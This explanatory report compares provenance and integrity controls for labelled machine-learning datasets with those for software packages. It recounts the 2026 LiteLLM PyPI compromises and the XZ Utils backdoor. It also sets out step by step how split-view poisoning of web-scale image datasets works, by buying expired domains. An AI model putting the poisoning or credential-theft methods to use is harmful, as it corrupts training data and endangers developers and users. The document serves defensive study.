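# Provenance and integrity controls for machine-learning datasets, compared with those for software dependencies

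## Software dependencies, labelled datasets and what there is to check

Provenance and integrity controls are technical measures that let the recipient of a digital file establish where it came from and whether anyone altered it on the way. Most of them come from software development, where almost every program uses packages that other people wrote. Each such package is a dependency of the program that uses it. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, counted the dependencies of a reference AI system that combines 48 open-source projects. The projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies. With the dependencies of those packages included, the full set comes to 11,508 packages and roughly 392 million lines of code. No team reads that much code before running it, so most of the checking has to be automatic.

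Machine-learning models also depend on their training data. A model's behaviour comes from its weights, a large set of numbers that training adjusts to fit examples. Many of those examples carry a label, a judgement that somebody attached to them. Model developers buy labelled examples from labelling vendors, companies that sell human-made labels, ratings, demonstrations and tasks. *AI Data Security* (2025), joint government guidance issued by the US National Security Agency, describes data as a vital element of the AI supply chain and recommends protecting it with digital signatures and provenance tracking, both of which already exist for software. Labelling vendors rarely supply either with the data they deliver.

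### The two supply chains

A file's supply chain is the sequence of steps and parties that produced it. A software package and a labelled dataset pass through roughly matching stages.

| Stage | Software package | Labelled dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Source code | The customer's specification |
| Production | A build platform | The vendor, its subcontractors and their annotators |
| Check before release | Tests and code review | Review by a second annotator or by vendor staff |
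| Handover | A registry | Delivery of a batch to the customer |
| Intake | An installer | The customer's data pipeline, which mixes the batch with other data |
| Use | A running program | Training |

A build turns source code, the text that programmers write and review, and the packages it depends on into a file that a computer can install. The developer publishes that file in a registry such as npm, which serves JavaScript programmers. An installer on the user's machine sends the registry a package name, receives a file, and repeats this for every dependency. Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), an industry specification, describes the registry in its *Build* track vocabulary as a mapping from changeable names to unchangeable files. The publisher can keep the same name for years while pointing it at new files, so anyone who can change the mapping controls what users of that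 name install.

The customer first writes a specification for the labelled dataset, which lists the permitted labels, explains how to apply them and sets a rule for settling disagreements between annotators, the people who produce the labels. Cesarano and Monperrus call this specification the annotation schema and note that the finished labels depend on its version, the pool of annotators and the rule for disagreements. The vendor may recruit the annotators itself or pass some of the work to subcontractors. If it uses subcontractors, the customer may have no contract with the people who did the labelling and may not even know their names. Reviewers check some or all of the work, and the vendor sends a batch, which is one delivery of labelled records.

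The customer's engineers then filter the batch, remove duplicates, set part of it aside for testing and combine the rest with data from elsewhere. Gan and Ghodsi (2025) note that engineers usually shuffle the examples at random just before training, so each portion of data that reaches the processor can contain examples from several providers. A check on the vendor's original file is of little use at that point, so *Sentry*, their system for authenticating datasets and models, attaches a separate check value to every data point.

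Changes are also easier to miss in datasets. A new release of a package normally has a new version number, but a data vendor can change its cleaning procedure between deliveries without issuing one. Cesarano and Monperrus observe that the change then enters the customer's dataset unnoticed unless the customer recorded the state of the source when the data arrived.

The two chains differ most at the starting point. SLSA defines source as whatever people directly wrote or reviewed, and its model traces provenance no further back. This is a sensible place to stop for code, which anyone can analyse. "Trust code, not individuals" is one of the SLSA specification's guiding principles for that reason, and because individuals make mistakes, lose control of their passwords and sometimes act maliciously. An analyst can check very little from a label alone. The word "spam" beside an email does not record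 the reasoning behind it, and its reliability depends a good deal on who typed it and under what instructions. If a customer applied the SLSA model literally to a batch of labels, the labels themselves would count as source, and the trace would end before it reached the annotator's working conditions, tools or qualifications.

### What labelling vendors sell

The simplest product of annotation is a classification. An annotator reads an email and marks it as spam or not spam, or draws a box around each pedestrian in a photograph and labels it. The specification lists the possible answers in advance, and two competent annotators should mostly agree.

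In a preference comparison, the annotator sees one question and two answers, often both from a model, and marks the better one. Developers use large sets of these rankings to tune a model towards answers that people prefer. Disagreement between annotators is weaker evidence of an error here, since two careful people can rank the same pair differently without either making a mistake.

A written demonstration is an annotator's answer to a question supplied by the customer, such as "explain this clause of a lease to the tenant". The annotator writes the reply a good model should give, and the model learns to imitate it. The customer is paying for a person's own writing, but the finished text seldom shows whether a person wrote it.

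Vendors also sell expert-written tasks with graders. A chemist, lawyer or programmer writes a hard problem and a way to score answers, which may be a test program, a reference solution, or a list of criteria that a person or another model applies. The developer has the model attempt the problem, perhaps many times, and uses the scores to train or evaluate it. A faulty grader can do more harm than one misclassified example, because it gives a wrong score to every attempt that triggers the fault, and training then rewards whatever the grader accepts. If the grader is a test program, however, it is ordinary software, and the controls for packages apply to it without adaptation.

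### Hashes, signatures and records

A cryptographic hash, or checksum, is a short value that a computer calculates from a file. *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2012), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), specifies the usual function, SHA-256. It accepts an input of almost any length and always returns 256 bits, which people write as 64 hexadecimal digits (0 to 9 and a to f). Any change to the input will, with very high probability, change the value. NIST also describes it as computationally infeasible to find two inputs with the same value, or to find an input that produces a given value.

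Suppose a record consists of a message, "Hello, world!", followed by a label, 0 for an ordinary message or 1 for spam. Bitcoin Wiki's *Proof of work*, an article about Bitcoin mining, gives the SHA-256 hashes of both possible records, "Hello, world!0" and "Hello, world!1".

| Record | SHA-256 value |
|---|---|
| `Hello, world!0` | `1312af178c253f84028d480a6adc1e25e81caa44c749ec81976192e2ec934c64` |
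| `Hello, world!1` | `e9afc424b79e4f6ab42d99c81156d3a17228d6e1eef4139be78e948a9332a7d8` |

Only the label differs, but the two values match in only 4 of their 64 places. Two random strings of that length would also match in 4 places on average, because each digit has sixteen possible values. A customer who holds the first value and calculates the second therefore knows that the record changed, but cannot tell from the values whether one label or the whole text changed. For a file of many records, a manifest (a list of every record or file with its own hash) narrows the search to the records that no longer match.

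A hash protects a file only if the reference value comes from somewhere the attacker cannot reach, because someone who can replace a file on a server can usually replace the hash printed next to it. Digital signatures address this problem with a private key, which the signer keeps secret, and a public key, which anyone may have. Signing software calculates the file's hash and combines it with the private key to make the signature. The recipient recalculates the hash and uses the public key to check it against the signature. In the University of Greenwich's teaching exercise *Integrity*, a student signs a small text file, and the checking program reports "Good signature" with the signer's name. After the student adds one line of text to the file, the same check reports "BAD signature". A good result shows that the holder of a particular key approved this particular file, but not that the key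 belongs to the person named or that the person is honest.

An attestation is a signed, machine-readable statement about how somebody made or checked a file. It makes a specific claim, whereas a bare signature indicates only approval. For example, a vendor could sign a statement that the file with the SHA-256 value beginning `e9afc424` passed second review on 3 March under version 4 of the instructions. The hash ties the claim to one exact file. Gan and Ghodsi use a layered format from software signing for attestations. The innermost layer lists the files and their hashes, a signature wraps that layer, and an outer layer holds the public key or certificates that a recipient needs to check the signature.

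Provenance is the record of who produced something, from what, when and by which steps. For the spam label above, it might state that annotator 117, employed by a named subcontractor, labelled the message on 2 March under version 4 of the instructions, and that reviewer 9 confirmed the label the next day. SLSA uses the word only for an attestation with this kind of content, so provenance in its sense is always authenticated. A vendor's spreadsheet with the same details is also provenance in the ordinary sense, but anyone with access can edit it.

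Lineage extends the record across a chain of datasets. Cesarano and Monperrus represent it as a graph whose points are files and whose lines are processing steps. If an engineer translates a set of English emails into French, merges the result with a vendor's batch of French emails and removes the duplicates, the final dataset has two parents, and the translated one has the English set as its own parent. An error in the English set can then reach a French spam filter whose developers have never heard of that set. A bill of materials, which lists a product's components, records some of the same information.

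### Integrity, provenance and validity

A customer who receives a new batch of labelled emails can ask whether the bytes are the same as those the vendor released (integrity). SLSA defines integrity more broadly, as protection against unauthorised modification at any stage of a product's life, but a hash from a trustworthy source is enough to check the narrower kind. The customer can also ask who produced the labels, from what and by which steps (provenance), and whether the content is right for its purpose (validity). A label lacks validity if it is wrong, or if somebody chose it to make the trained model misbehave, which is one form of poisoning.

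People tend to run these questions together, and a good answer to one of them can pass for an answer to all. Each can fail alone:

- **Integrity.** A faulty disk flips a single bit, and a full stop in one email becomes a comma. The email is still spam, so its label is still right, and the account of who labelled it and how is still true. The hash no longer matches.
- **Provenance.** The vendor's records state that its own trained staff did the labelling. In fact a subcontractor's annotators did it, and did it well. Every label is correct and the file arrives unchanged, but the record is false.
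- **Validity.** An annotator misreads the instructions and marks newsletters as spam, and the reviewer misses it. The records truthfully name the annotator, the reviewer and the version of the instructions. The file arrives exactly as the vendor released it, with the wrong labels in place.

In practice, these checks support one another. A provenance record is of little use without a hash to identify the file it describes. It can also help find invalid labels, because once the customer finds a few misfiled newsletters, the record shows which other emails the same annotator handled. Provenance cannot establish that a label is correct, and the software frameworks do not cover the equivalent question for code. The SLSA specification excludes both code quality and organisations that deliberately produce malicious software, so a package with a matching hash, a valid signature and complete provenance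 can still be a bad program.

### Testing a package and testing a label

Software buyers can also test a package by running it on an isolated machine, giving it inputs with known answers and checking the output. Cesarano and Monperrus describe traditional software as failing loudly, meaning that a package incompatible with its environment produces an error when the build starts or the program runs, usually with a trace that leads to the source. A trial run tests the software directly, but it can miss a malicious package that behaves normally until a certain date or on every machine but one.

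Unlike a software dependency, a label cannot be run. Its influence appears only after training, for example when a spam filter misjudges an email, and by then it is one of a great many labels that shaped the same weights. AI systems fail silently, as Cesarano and Monperrus put it. They keep returning plausible results, and the usual monitoring of speed and error rates does not detect the problem. Retraining the model without the suspect label is also a weak test, because two runs of the same procedure on the same machines end with different weights. The order in which processors carry out and round their calculations varies, and the resulting differences grow over millions of steps. The buyer would have to distinguish the effect of one label from these differences.

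The direct way to check a label is to have a second annotator label the same email without seeing the first answer. If the two disagree, the buyer needs a third person or a rule to decide between them. The second label costs about as much as the first, so checking a whole batch would roughly double the price of the labels, and a buyer on an ordinary budget can check only a sample.

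## How software packages are verified: the LiteLLM compromise of 2026

LiteLLM is an open-source Python package that gives programs a single interface to language models from many providers. Machines that run it usually hold access keys for those providers, and often cloud passwords as well. In March 2026 attackers stole the credentials that the project uses to publish to PyPI, the main registry for Python packages, and used them to release two versions that copied secrets from the machines of anyone who installed them. The attackers did not change the project's source code, so the attack is a test of what a user can check about a package without relying on the registry. The project adopted several new controls afterwards, and attackers defeated some of them in October.

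### How the attackers obtained the publishing credentials

The attack began with another project, Trivy, an open-source scanner that searches software for known vulnerabilities. According to Akamai (2026), a criminal group known as TeamPCP stole an access token through a misconfigured automated job in Trivy's repository on GitHub, a site that hosts source code. Three weeks later, on 19 March, the group used the token against Trivy.

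LiteLLM ran the scanner Trivy in its release pipeline, the automated sequence of steps that tests, builds and publishes each version. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), the company's own account of the theft, describes how the pipeline exposed the credentials. The pipeline did not specify a version of Trivy, so it could install a compromised one. Every step ran in a shared environment on CircleCI, a hosted build service, and the credentials for publishing to PyPI were stored there as fixed values. Because nothing in the pipeline separated the scanner from these credentials, the compromised version could read them, even though scanning did not require them.

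With the PyPI credentials, the attackers no longer needed LiteLLM's pipeline. They uploaded their own files straight to the registry under the project's name.

### The malicious versions of 24 March

The first malicious version, 1.82.7, carried its code in a file of LiteLLM's gateway component, which ran when a program loaded that component. Version 1.82.8 added a file called `litellm_init.pth`. Python processes files of this type every time it starts, so the second version also affected programs that never used LiteLLM. The malicious code collected cloud credentials, database passwords and the keys administrators use to log in to servers, then encrypted them and sent them to a domain that imitated LiteLLM's own.

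A bug in the malware exposed the compromise by crashing an engineer's computer. According to FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), a plugin in the engineer's code editor had installed LiteLLM as a dependency. The `.pth` file started a second Python process, which processed the same file and started a third, and so on until the machine crashed. The engineer traced the crash to the package and found that GitHub had no release numbered 1.82.8. FutureSearch reported the package to PyPI and the maintainers. Hundreds of automated accounts then flooded the public discussion of the problem on GitHub, and somebody closed it from the project owner's account.

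| Time on 24 March (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:39 | Attackers upload 1.82.7 |
| 10:52 | Attackers upload 1.82.8 |
| 11:48 | FutureSearch discovers the malware |
| About 11:58 | PyPI receives the first report |
| About 13:11 | PyPI quarantines the project |
| By 16:00 | PyPI and LiteLLM delete both versions |

The times for the first report and the quarantine come from adding the intervals in PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) to the time of the first upload. PyPI counts 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, and it is the better source for when it acted because it runs the registry. The figure of about 40 minutes in LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), which many news reports repeat, is almost certainly too short, because it would put the quarantine at about 11:19, before the discovery that Integrity360, a security company, dates to 11:48. *My minute-by-minute response to the LiteLLM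 malware attack* (Willison, 2026) also quotes the finder's working transcript, in which a fresh download from PyPI still contained the malicious file.

Reports also differ on the day of discovery. CraftedSignal's *Malicious LiteLLM Versions Harvest Credentials* (2026) gives 25 March, while LiteLLM and FutureSearch give 24 March, with times. OSV (2026), a public database of vulnerable and malicious packages, has an automated analysis entry for version 1.82.8 stamped 11:15 UTC on 24 March, which rules out 25 March.

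### Counting the downloads and the victims

Users downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times. PyPI compares this with LiteLLM's normal traffic of 15 to 20 million installations a week, or roughly 1,700 a minute. At that rate, about 258,000 installations would be expected in 152 minutes, and the malicious downloads equal about 46 per cent of that total. PyPI concludes that 40 to 50 per cent of installations took the newest version available. The number of affected machines is less certain, because an automated build system may download the same package many times a day.

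Estimates of the damage appeared in August. ITPro's *The LiteLLM supply chain attack this year could be the biggest ever* reports a count by the security company CloudSEK of more than 2,500 exposed organisations and 434,000 build pipelines. SOCRadar describes the 434,000 as files from pipelines, so there would be fewer pipelines if some produced several files. CloudSEK cautions that exposure does not prove that anyone broke into an organisation. Corgea (2026) cites another analysis that counts 78,330 secrets across 2,186 organisations, but that analysis covers the whole campaign from 19 to 24 March, including the days before the attackers reached LiteLLM. The two counts of organisations are reasonably close, but neither isolates the harm from LiteLLM. The OECD's *Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM Exposes AI Data, Disrupts Industry Partnerships* names Mercor, an AI recruiting company, as one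 victim.

### Version pins and lockfile hashes

A developer can ask an installer for "litellm" or pin the request to an exact version, such as litellm 1.82.6. A lockfile pins every dependency, including packages the developer didn't choose directly, and stores the SHA-256 hash of each file. The installer hashes each file it downloads and stops if the result doesn't match the lockfile. PyPI recommends tools that write lockfiles with hashes, and warns that the common command `pip freeze` records only versions.

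A lockfile that listed LiteLLM 1.82.6 would have stopped the attack on that user. LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-to-run copy of the program and its dependencies, pinned those dependencies to specific versions, and LiteLLM reports that the image's users were unaffected. The plugin at FutureSearch had no such protection.

Pinning the version provided this protection, and the hash added little. The Python Developer Tooling Handbook points out that the malicious package was a genuine PyPI upload with valid hashes. PyPI calculates a hash for whatever file it receives, so a user who asked for the newest version would have received a malicious file and a matching hash, both from PyPI. A developer who refreshed a lockfile at noon on 24 March would have recorded the malicious file's hash as the approved one, and later installations would have accepted the file because it matched.

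The stored hash lets a user detect changes to a file they have already chosen. If a company keeps local copies of packages and an intruder replaces its copy of LiteLLM 1.82.6, the version number is still right but the hash no longer matches. This is an integrity check in the narrow sense, and it does not help a user decide whether to accept a new version.

LiteLLM could have applied the same control to Trivy by pinning an earlier, clean version of the scanner. This would probably have kept the compromised version out of the pipeline, if the pin referred to code that could not be changed. Developers often refer to a GitHub release by a tag, a readable name such as "v1", which anyone with write access can move to different code. PyPI therefore recommends pinning to a commit hash, which Git calculates from the code and its history.

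Pins also hold back security fixes, so developers eventually have to update them. PyPI suggests a dependency cooldown, a setting that makes the installer ignore any version less than, for example, three days old. A three-day cooldown would have stopped the March attack with more than two days to spare. If every user waits, though, bad versions may be discovered later, since discovery may depend on somebody installing them. Automated scanners may partly solve this problem. The OSV entry is timestamped 23 minutes after the upload of 1.82.8 and 33 minutes before the discovery at FutureSearch, which suggests that scanners can examine new packages without waiting for a victim. Urgent fixes still need an exception, and two common update tools, Dependabot and Renovate, skip the cooldown for security updates by default.

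### Trusted publishing

PyPI traditionally accepts uploads from anyone who presents a valid API token, a long password that stays valid until someone revokes it. LiteLLM had a credential of this kind in its pipeline. Trusted publishing replaces the stored token with an identity check at the moment of release:

1. The maintainer registers the permitted repository and workflow (the file of instructions for an automatic job) with PyPI.
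2. When the release job runs, the build platform gives it a signed statement that names the repository and the workflow.
3. The job sends the statement to PyPI, which checks the signature and compares the names with the registered ones.
4. If they match, PyPI returns an upload token that expires after about fifteen minutes.

Trusted publishing would probably have stopped the March attack, because the compromised scanner would have found no PyPI password to steal. LiteLLM would first have had to move its releases off CircleCI, since PyPI supports trusted publishing only from GitHub, GitLab, Google Cloud Build and ActiveState. It would also have had to revoke its old token, because registering a trusted publisher does not cancel existing tokens.

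Trusted publishing and isolated release steps each leave a gap without the other. For example, a compromised scanner that runs inside the release job can request the short-lived token and publish a package before the token expires fifteen minutes later. Dholakia and Jaff planned to adopt both measures at the same time, with tests, security scans and publishing each run in an isolated environment.

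### Signatures with Sigstore

Trusted publishing protects the route into the registry but gives the user no proof to check after download. A signature can supply that proof. Traditional signing depends on a private key that the developer must store for years, and a thief who copies it can sign anything. Sigstore, a free signing service for open-source software, avoids the stored key. A release job uses it as follows:

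1. The signing program creates a new key pair.
2. The job sends Sigstore's certificate authority the public key and the build platform's signed statement of the job's identity.
3. The authority checks the statement and issues a certificate that links the public key to the repository and workflow. The certificate is valid for about ten minutes.
4. The program signs the package's hash and discards the private key.
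5. The program records the signature and certificate in a transparency log, a public list that accepts new entries but no changes to old ones.

The certificate is valid for only ten minutes, but the log shows that the signature existed during that time, so users can still verify the signature after the certificate expires. The log's operator cannot delete or alter an entry without detection, because the log combines the hashes of all its entries into one value, which would change. Project maintainers can also search the log for signatures in their project's name that they did not make.

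The user must then verify the signature and check that the certificate identifies the workflow that normally publishes LiteLLM. The second check is needed because anyone can obtain a valid Sigstore signature for a malicious file under their own name.

In March the attackers uploaded their files from outside the pipeline and could not have obtained a certificate in its name. If LiteLLM had already signed its releases this way, the two malicious versions would have been the only ones without a signature. An installer set to require the signature would have refused them. PyPI did not require signatures, so an ordinary installer would have accepted them, and the missing signatures would have served only as evidence afterwards.

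PyPI calls its version of these signatures digital attestations. They became the default in October 2024 for projects that use trusted publishing with the standard GitHub tool. In *PyPI now supports digital attestations*, Willison quotes an estimate by the security company Trail of Bits that roughly 20,000 packages could then attest to their origin without further work. That was under 4 per cent of the more than half a million projects on PyPI. The estimate is now two years old, and it includes packages that could attest but had not yet done so. The JavaScript registry npm has offered Sigstore-based attestations since 2023, and they are also optional. Even popular packages can lack attestations. LiteLLM had millions of weekly downloads and still published with a stored password.

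After the March attack, LiteLLM began signing its Docker images with cosign, Sigstore's signing program, using the same key for every release. Users check an image against the public key in LiteLLM's GitHub repository, and LiteLLM recommends fetching that key by commit hash so that nobody can substitute another.

### in-toto statements and SLSA build levels

The in-toto project defines a standard format for attestations, which both PyPI and npm use. An in-toto statement has a subject, which identifies the files by hash, and a predicate, which contains the claim about them. A predicate type tells the checking program what kind of claim to expect. LiteLLM's later audit published a hash and a source commit for version 1.82.6, and a build statement with those values would contain roughly the following:

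| Part of the statement | Content |
|---|---|
| Subject | The package file, with the SHA-256 value beginning `164a3ef3e19f309e` |
| Predicate type | SLSA build provenance |
| Predicate | Source repository `BerriAI/litellm`, commit `38d477507dad`, the build platform, the workflow and the time of the build |

The same format can carry other claims, such as the result of a test or a vulnerability scan. Whether a claim can be trusted depends on who produced the statement and whether anyone else could have tampered with it, not on the format. SLSA grades these two factors in its build levels.

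- Build level 1 requires provenance for the package, but a developer could forge it easily.
- At level 2, a hosted build platform generates and signs the provenance, so a forger has to attack the platform or find a flaw in it.
- Level 3 adds isolation between builds and keeps the signing key out of reach of the build's own steps. A malicious tool inside the build can still damage the package, but it cannot rewrite the record of where the build ran and which source it used.

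In March, provenance at any level would have had much the same effect as a signature. The malicious files had no provenance, so a user who required it from LiteLLM's repository would have rejected them, and other users would have noticed nothing. Even level 3 would not have prevented the theft, because it protects the key that signs the provenance, and the attackers took a PyPI password that was in the same environment as the scanner.

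### Reproducible builds

A build is reproducible if anyone who repeats it from the same source with the same tools gets a bit-for-bit identical file. Most builds are not reproducible by default. They may store the build time, list files in a varying order or use a slightly different compiler (the program that translates source code into machine code). Once developers remove these differences, an independent party can rebuild the package and compare hashes instead of trusting the developer's build machine.

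An independent rebuild would have exposed the March attack quickly, because GitHub had no release 1.82.8 to rebuild from. But it would have protected only users who waited for the result before installing the package.

LiteLLM's engineers ran a simpler check after the attack. They downloaded 20 earlier PyPI releases, scanned them for signs of the malware and compared their contents with the corresponding commits on GitHub. All 20 matched. This method works well for Python because a package often contains the source files, which a reviewer can compare line by line. Compiled code doesn't resemble its source, so a reproducible build is a much clearer test for it.

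### The second compromise, in October

By October, LiteLLM had trusted publishing and signed images. *LiteLLM*, an article in the German trade magazine IT-Administrator, reports that only one account, tied to a particular office laptop, could publish a release. On 21 October the project nevertheless released a malicious version, 1.107.0. LiteLLM (2026) acknowledges that its own pipeline built, signed and published it.

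Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, trace the compromise to a configuration file that an employee committed to a public repository in May. The file contained the master key to an experimental internal system. The team removed the file and marked the exposed keys for revocation, but never revoked the master key. On 10 October an attacker used that key to enter the system and found a GitHub token belonging to an owner of the organisation. The attacker then used that token to steal the tokens of two more engineers.

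The attacker first proposed a change that would make the release process fetch its code from another repository. When it was not approved, the attacker used the owner's token to switch off the restriction blocking it and pushed the change directly. LiteLLM had also relaxed its release rule that week so that any engineer could start a release and any other could approve it. The attacker used one stolen token to start a release and another to approve it. Jensen and Wang note that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove the rule anyway.

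The malicious package was available for an hour and 44 minutes. The security company Wiz, cited in The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026), puts its downloads at about 49,000. The official Docker image had been safe in March, but this time the pipeline also published malicious images.

Trusted publishing and signing both worked as designed. The registered pipeline published the package, and the signature was valid. But Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that the build record for the Docker image named its source as `Berri-AI/litellm`, with a hyphen that the genuine `BerriAI/litellm` lacks. A program that compared the two names would have rejected the image, although a person skimming the record could easily miss the difference. SLSA recommends that users make this kind of comparison by deciding in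 advance which source they expect and checking the provenance against it.

| Control | March attack | October attack |
|---|---|---|
| Pin to an earlier version | Would have stopped it | Would have stopped it |
| Three-day cooldown | Would have stopped it | Would have stopped it |
| Trusted publishing | Would probably have stopped it, but LiteLLM did not use it | Missed it |
| Signature from the pipeline | Would have been absent, which stops only users who require one | Missed it |
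| Build provenance | Would have been absent, with the same effect | Named the wrong source, which stops only users who check |
| Rebuild from the official source | Would have shown it afterwards | Would have shown it afterwards |

A rebuild would have worked in October because the official source for 1.107.0 on GitHub was clean. All controls that compare a package with its source depend on the source being clean, and a malicious maintainer can corrupt it. The best-known case is the backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool that most Linux systems include. A contributor using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years doing useful work on the project and became a maintainer. In February and March 2024, Jia Tan released versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1, which contained a hidden way into servers that loaded the affected library during remote login. Both releases had valid signatures from Jia Tan's own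 key. Most of the malicious code was hidden in test files in the public repository, but the script that activated it appeared only in the release archives. Comparing the archives with the repository would have turned up the script, but such archives routinely contained generated files that the repository lacked. A reproducible build from the archive would have reproduced the backdoor. Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, found it in late March because remote logins on his test machine took about half a second too long. Integrity and provenance were both in order, in the sense that the named maintainer had released exactly those files, but the files themselves were malicious.

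### Finding the affected machines

In March, companies that used LiteLLM had to find out quickly whether any of their machines had installed 1.82.7 or 1.82.8. Because releases are numbered, administrators could check a machine's current version with one command. LiteLLM also published the name of the `.pth` file and the domains the malware contacted, so administrators could look for traces even where someone had since updated the package.

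Build systems were harder to check, because many of them delete their working environment after each job. LiteLLM published two scripts from a community member that search the job logs instead. The scripts list every job that ran in a chosen period, download each job's log and look for the package name followed by either version number. Because the upload time is known, a company with thousands of jobs a week needs to examine only those from a few hours of one day.

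Lists of installed packages speed up the search further. OSV's advisory on the attack (2026) gives the package's standard identifier, `pkg:pypi/litellm`, which security tools can match against a company's lockfiles and bills of materials. Matching also finds copies that nobody installed on purpose, like the one at FutureSearch. A company without such lists has to inspect its machines one by one, including those whose owners have never heard of LiteLLM.

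The search identifies where credentials leaked but does not make them safe. CloudSEK's researchers told ITPro that a stolen key keeps working until its owner revokes it, even after the malicious package is gone. LiteLLM therefore advised users to replace every credential on an affected machine.

Less evidence was available for the October investigation. Help Net Security reported that the attacker had used one of the stolen accounts to delete the records of the release jobs. On the day after the attack, LiteLLM still suspected that the attacker had got in through a recently patched vulnerability. It identified the unrevoked key a day later.

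## Checksums for datasets published as lists of links

A registry such as PyPI stores the packages it lists, but most publishers of very large image datasets release only an index, a table in which each row holds an image's web address and its label or caption. Each user downloads the images from the sites that host them, and the owners of those sites can replace or delete an image at any time without the index changing. A caption that was correct at publication can therefore end up paired with an image it does not describe.

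### Why publishers release links

An index of links is easier to distribute than the data it points to. LAION-5B, which the non-profit LAION released in 2022, has about 5.8 billion rows. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) gives the total size of the linked images as several hundred terabytes. According to the PyPI page for *img2dataset*, the most widely used download program, ten machines took seven days to download them all.

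Copyright and privacy are also reasons to publish links instead of images. Most of the images belong to other people, and a publisher who releases only links does not redistribute their work. If someone takes a family photograph offline, later users of the index no longer receive it. LAION's datasets cover material from across the public web, and LAION (2024) states that it has never distributed image content itself.

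Smaller labelled collections are also published as lists of links. Incidents1M, a set of photographs of disasters and accidents, is published as a file that matches labels to web addresses. *Theia* (2026), a project that rebuilt part of the collection, attributes this format to copyright and the cost of bandwidth.

### Buying expired domains

Carlini and colleagues showed in 2023 that an attacker could exploit the gap between the publisher's view of an image and a later user's. They called the attack split-view poisoning, and it needs no break-in:

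1. The publisher records the address of a photograph and its caption, for example "apple on a table".
2. The website's owner stops paying for the domain name, and the registration lapses.
3. An attacker finds the domain in the public index, buys it and puts a different image at the same address.
4. Everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards receives the attacker's image with the original caption.

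The attacker cannot edit the captions, but can choose domains whose captions suit the attack. The attacker also does not need to know when anyone will download the dataset, because the domain serves the new image for as long as the attacker keeps paying for it.

The researchers looked up every domain in ten datasets from two data centres, in May and again in August 2022, and counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups failed. They ranked the domains that were for sale by the number of images each dollar would buy. At July 2023 prices, less than $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01 per cent of the images in any of the ten datasets. For LAION-400M, an earlier LAION dataset with about 408 million rows, that is roughly 40,000 images. Previous poisoning experiments had succeeded with that percentage or less.

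Older datasets had more expired domains, but new ones had some too. On 30 August 2022, the day COYO-700M was released, the researchers found that $1,000 would buy domains hosting 0.1 per cent of its images. The publisher had spent nearly a year collecting the links, and some of the earliest domains had expired before the release.

The attack affects only people who download the images after the domain changes hands, so Carlini and colleagues also measured how often that happens. They bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests they received. They counted a visitor as a dataset user only if it requested at least 90 per cent of that dataset's images on the six domains, and if those images made up at least half of its requests. Over six months they recorded more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They answered each request with a "not found" message, so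 the users received fewer images.

The researchers found no sign that anyone had carried out the attack. In Conceptual Captions, a 2018 dataset of 3.3 million captioned images, they checked the domains that hosted more than ten images. Only one had changed owners and begun to serve visibly different images, and its new owner was a speculator who returned an advertisement for every request. The search of LAION-400M was weaker because nobody had saved the original images, so the researchers had to compare numerical summaries of them. They counted about 183 million changed images by August 2022 and saw nothing malicious in a sample of a few thousand domains.

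### Which datasets had hashes

The standard remedy is for the publisher to record each image's SHA-256 hash in its row of the index at the time of collection, and for the download program to discard any file that does not match. This prevents the new owner of an expired domain from passing off a different image as the original.

Only the two smallest of the ten datasets offered such hashes before the researchers contacted the maintainers. The table also includes three datasets that appeared after the first version of the paper.

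| Dataset | Released | Rows | On expired domains | Hashes of the images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | Yes, from version 1.2 |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 100,000 | 4.51% | Yes |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 million | 3.70% | No |
| Conceptual Captions | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | Added after the warning |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 million | 1.19% | Added after the warning |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | Added after the warning |
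| LAION-5B (three datasets) | 2022 | 5.9 billion | 0.29% to 0.55% | Added after the warning |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | Perceptual hash only |
| Multimodal C4 | 2023 | 375 million | 0.14% | No |
| Falcon RefinedWeb | 2023 | 276 million | 0.24% | No |
| OBELISC | 2023 | 353 million | 0.09% | No |

LAION-5B included one column of hashes at its release, but LAION calculated them from the text of the URL and caption, so they would stay the same even if the image at the URL changed.

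Published hashes are also useful only if a program compares them with the downloaded files. PubFig and FaceScrub had no official download program, so users relied on third-party scripts. Carlini and colleagues examined the six most popular scripts for each dataset and found only one per dataset that could verify the hashes. The FaceScrub script did so by default, while PubFig users had to run a separate program afterwards.

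Most downloads of the larger datasets use one program, img2dataset, which made about three quarters of the requests to the researchers' domains. The researchers added an option to it that verifies SHA-256 values, but according to PyPI's page for version 1.47.0, this option is off by default. The program calculates a SHA-256 value for each image by default, but only stores it with the other details of the download. If an attacker has replaced an image, the stored hash will match the replacement, just as a lockfile refreshed during an attack records the hash of the compromised package.

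A user also has to decide before the download starts whether to verify the images. By default, img2dataset shrinks each image to 256 by 256 pixels and saves it as a new JPEG. The saved file has different bytes from the original, so its hash will not match the published one even if the website served the right image.

Carlini and colleagues write that LAION's datasets now come with SHA-256 hashes, while LAION's own account and the img2dataset instructions refer to MD5. MD5 is the older and weaker function. Someone who designs two files together can give them the same MD5 hash. MD5 is still useful here because the buyer of an expired domain would have to match the hash of an image that someone else made, which remains impractical.

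All of this assumes that the index is genuine, and the defence proposed by Carlini and colleagues assumes that the maintainer is honest. For the longer term, they propose a public log of every address, caption and hash, similar to Sigstore's log of software signatures. With such a log, a maintainer, or an intruder in the maintainer's account, could not give different users different versions of the index without leaving evidence.

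### The cost of discarding mismatches

Websites often change their images for ordinary reasons. A site may compress them more heavily to save bandwidth, crop them to fit a new layout or upload a sharper version. Each of these changes alters the hash, just as a malicious change would.

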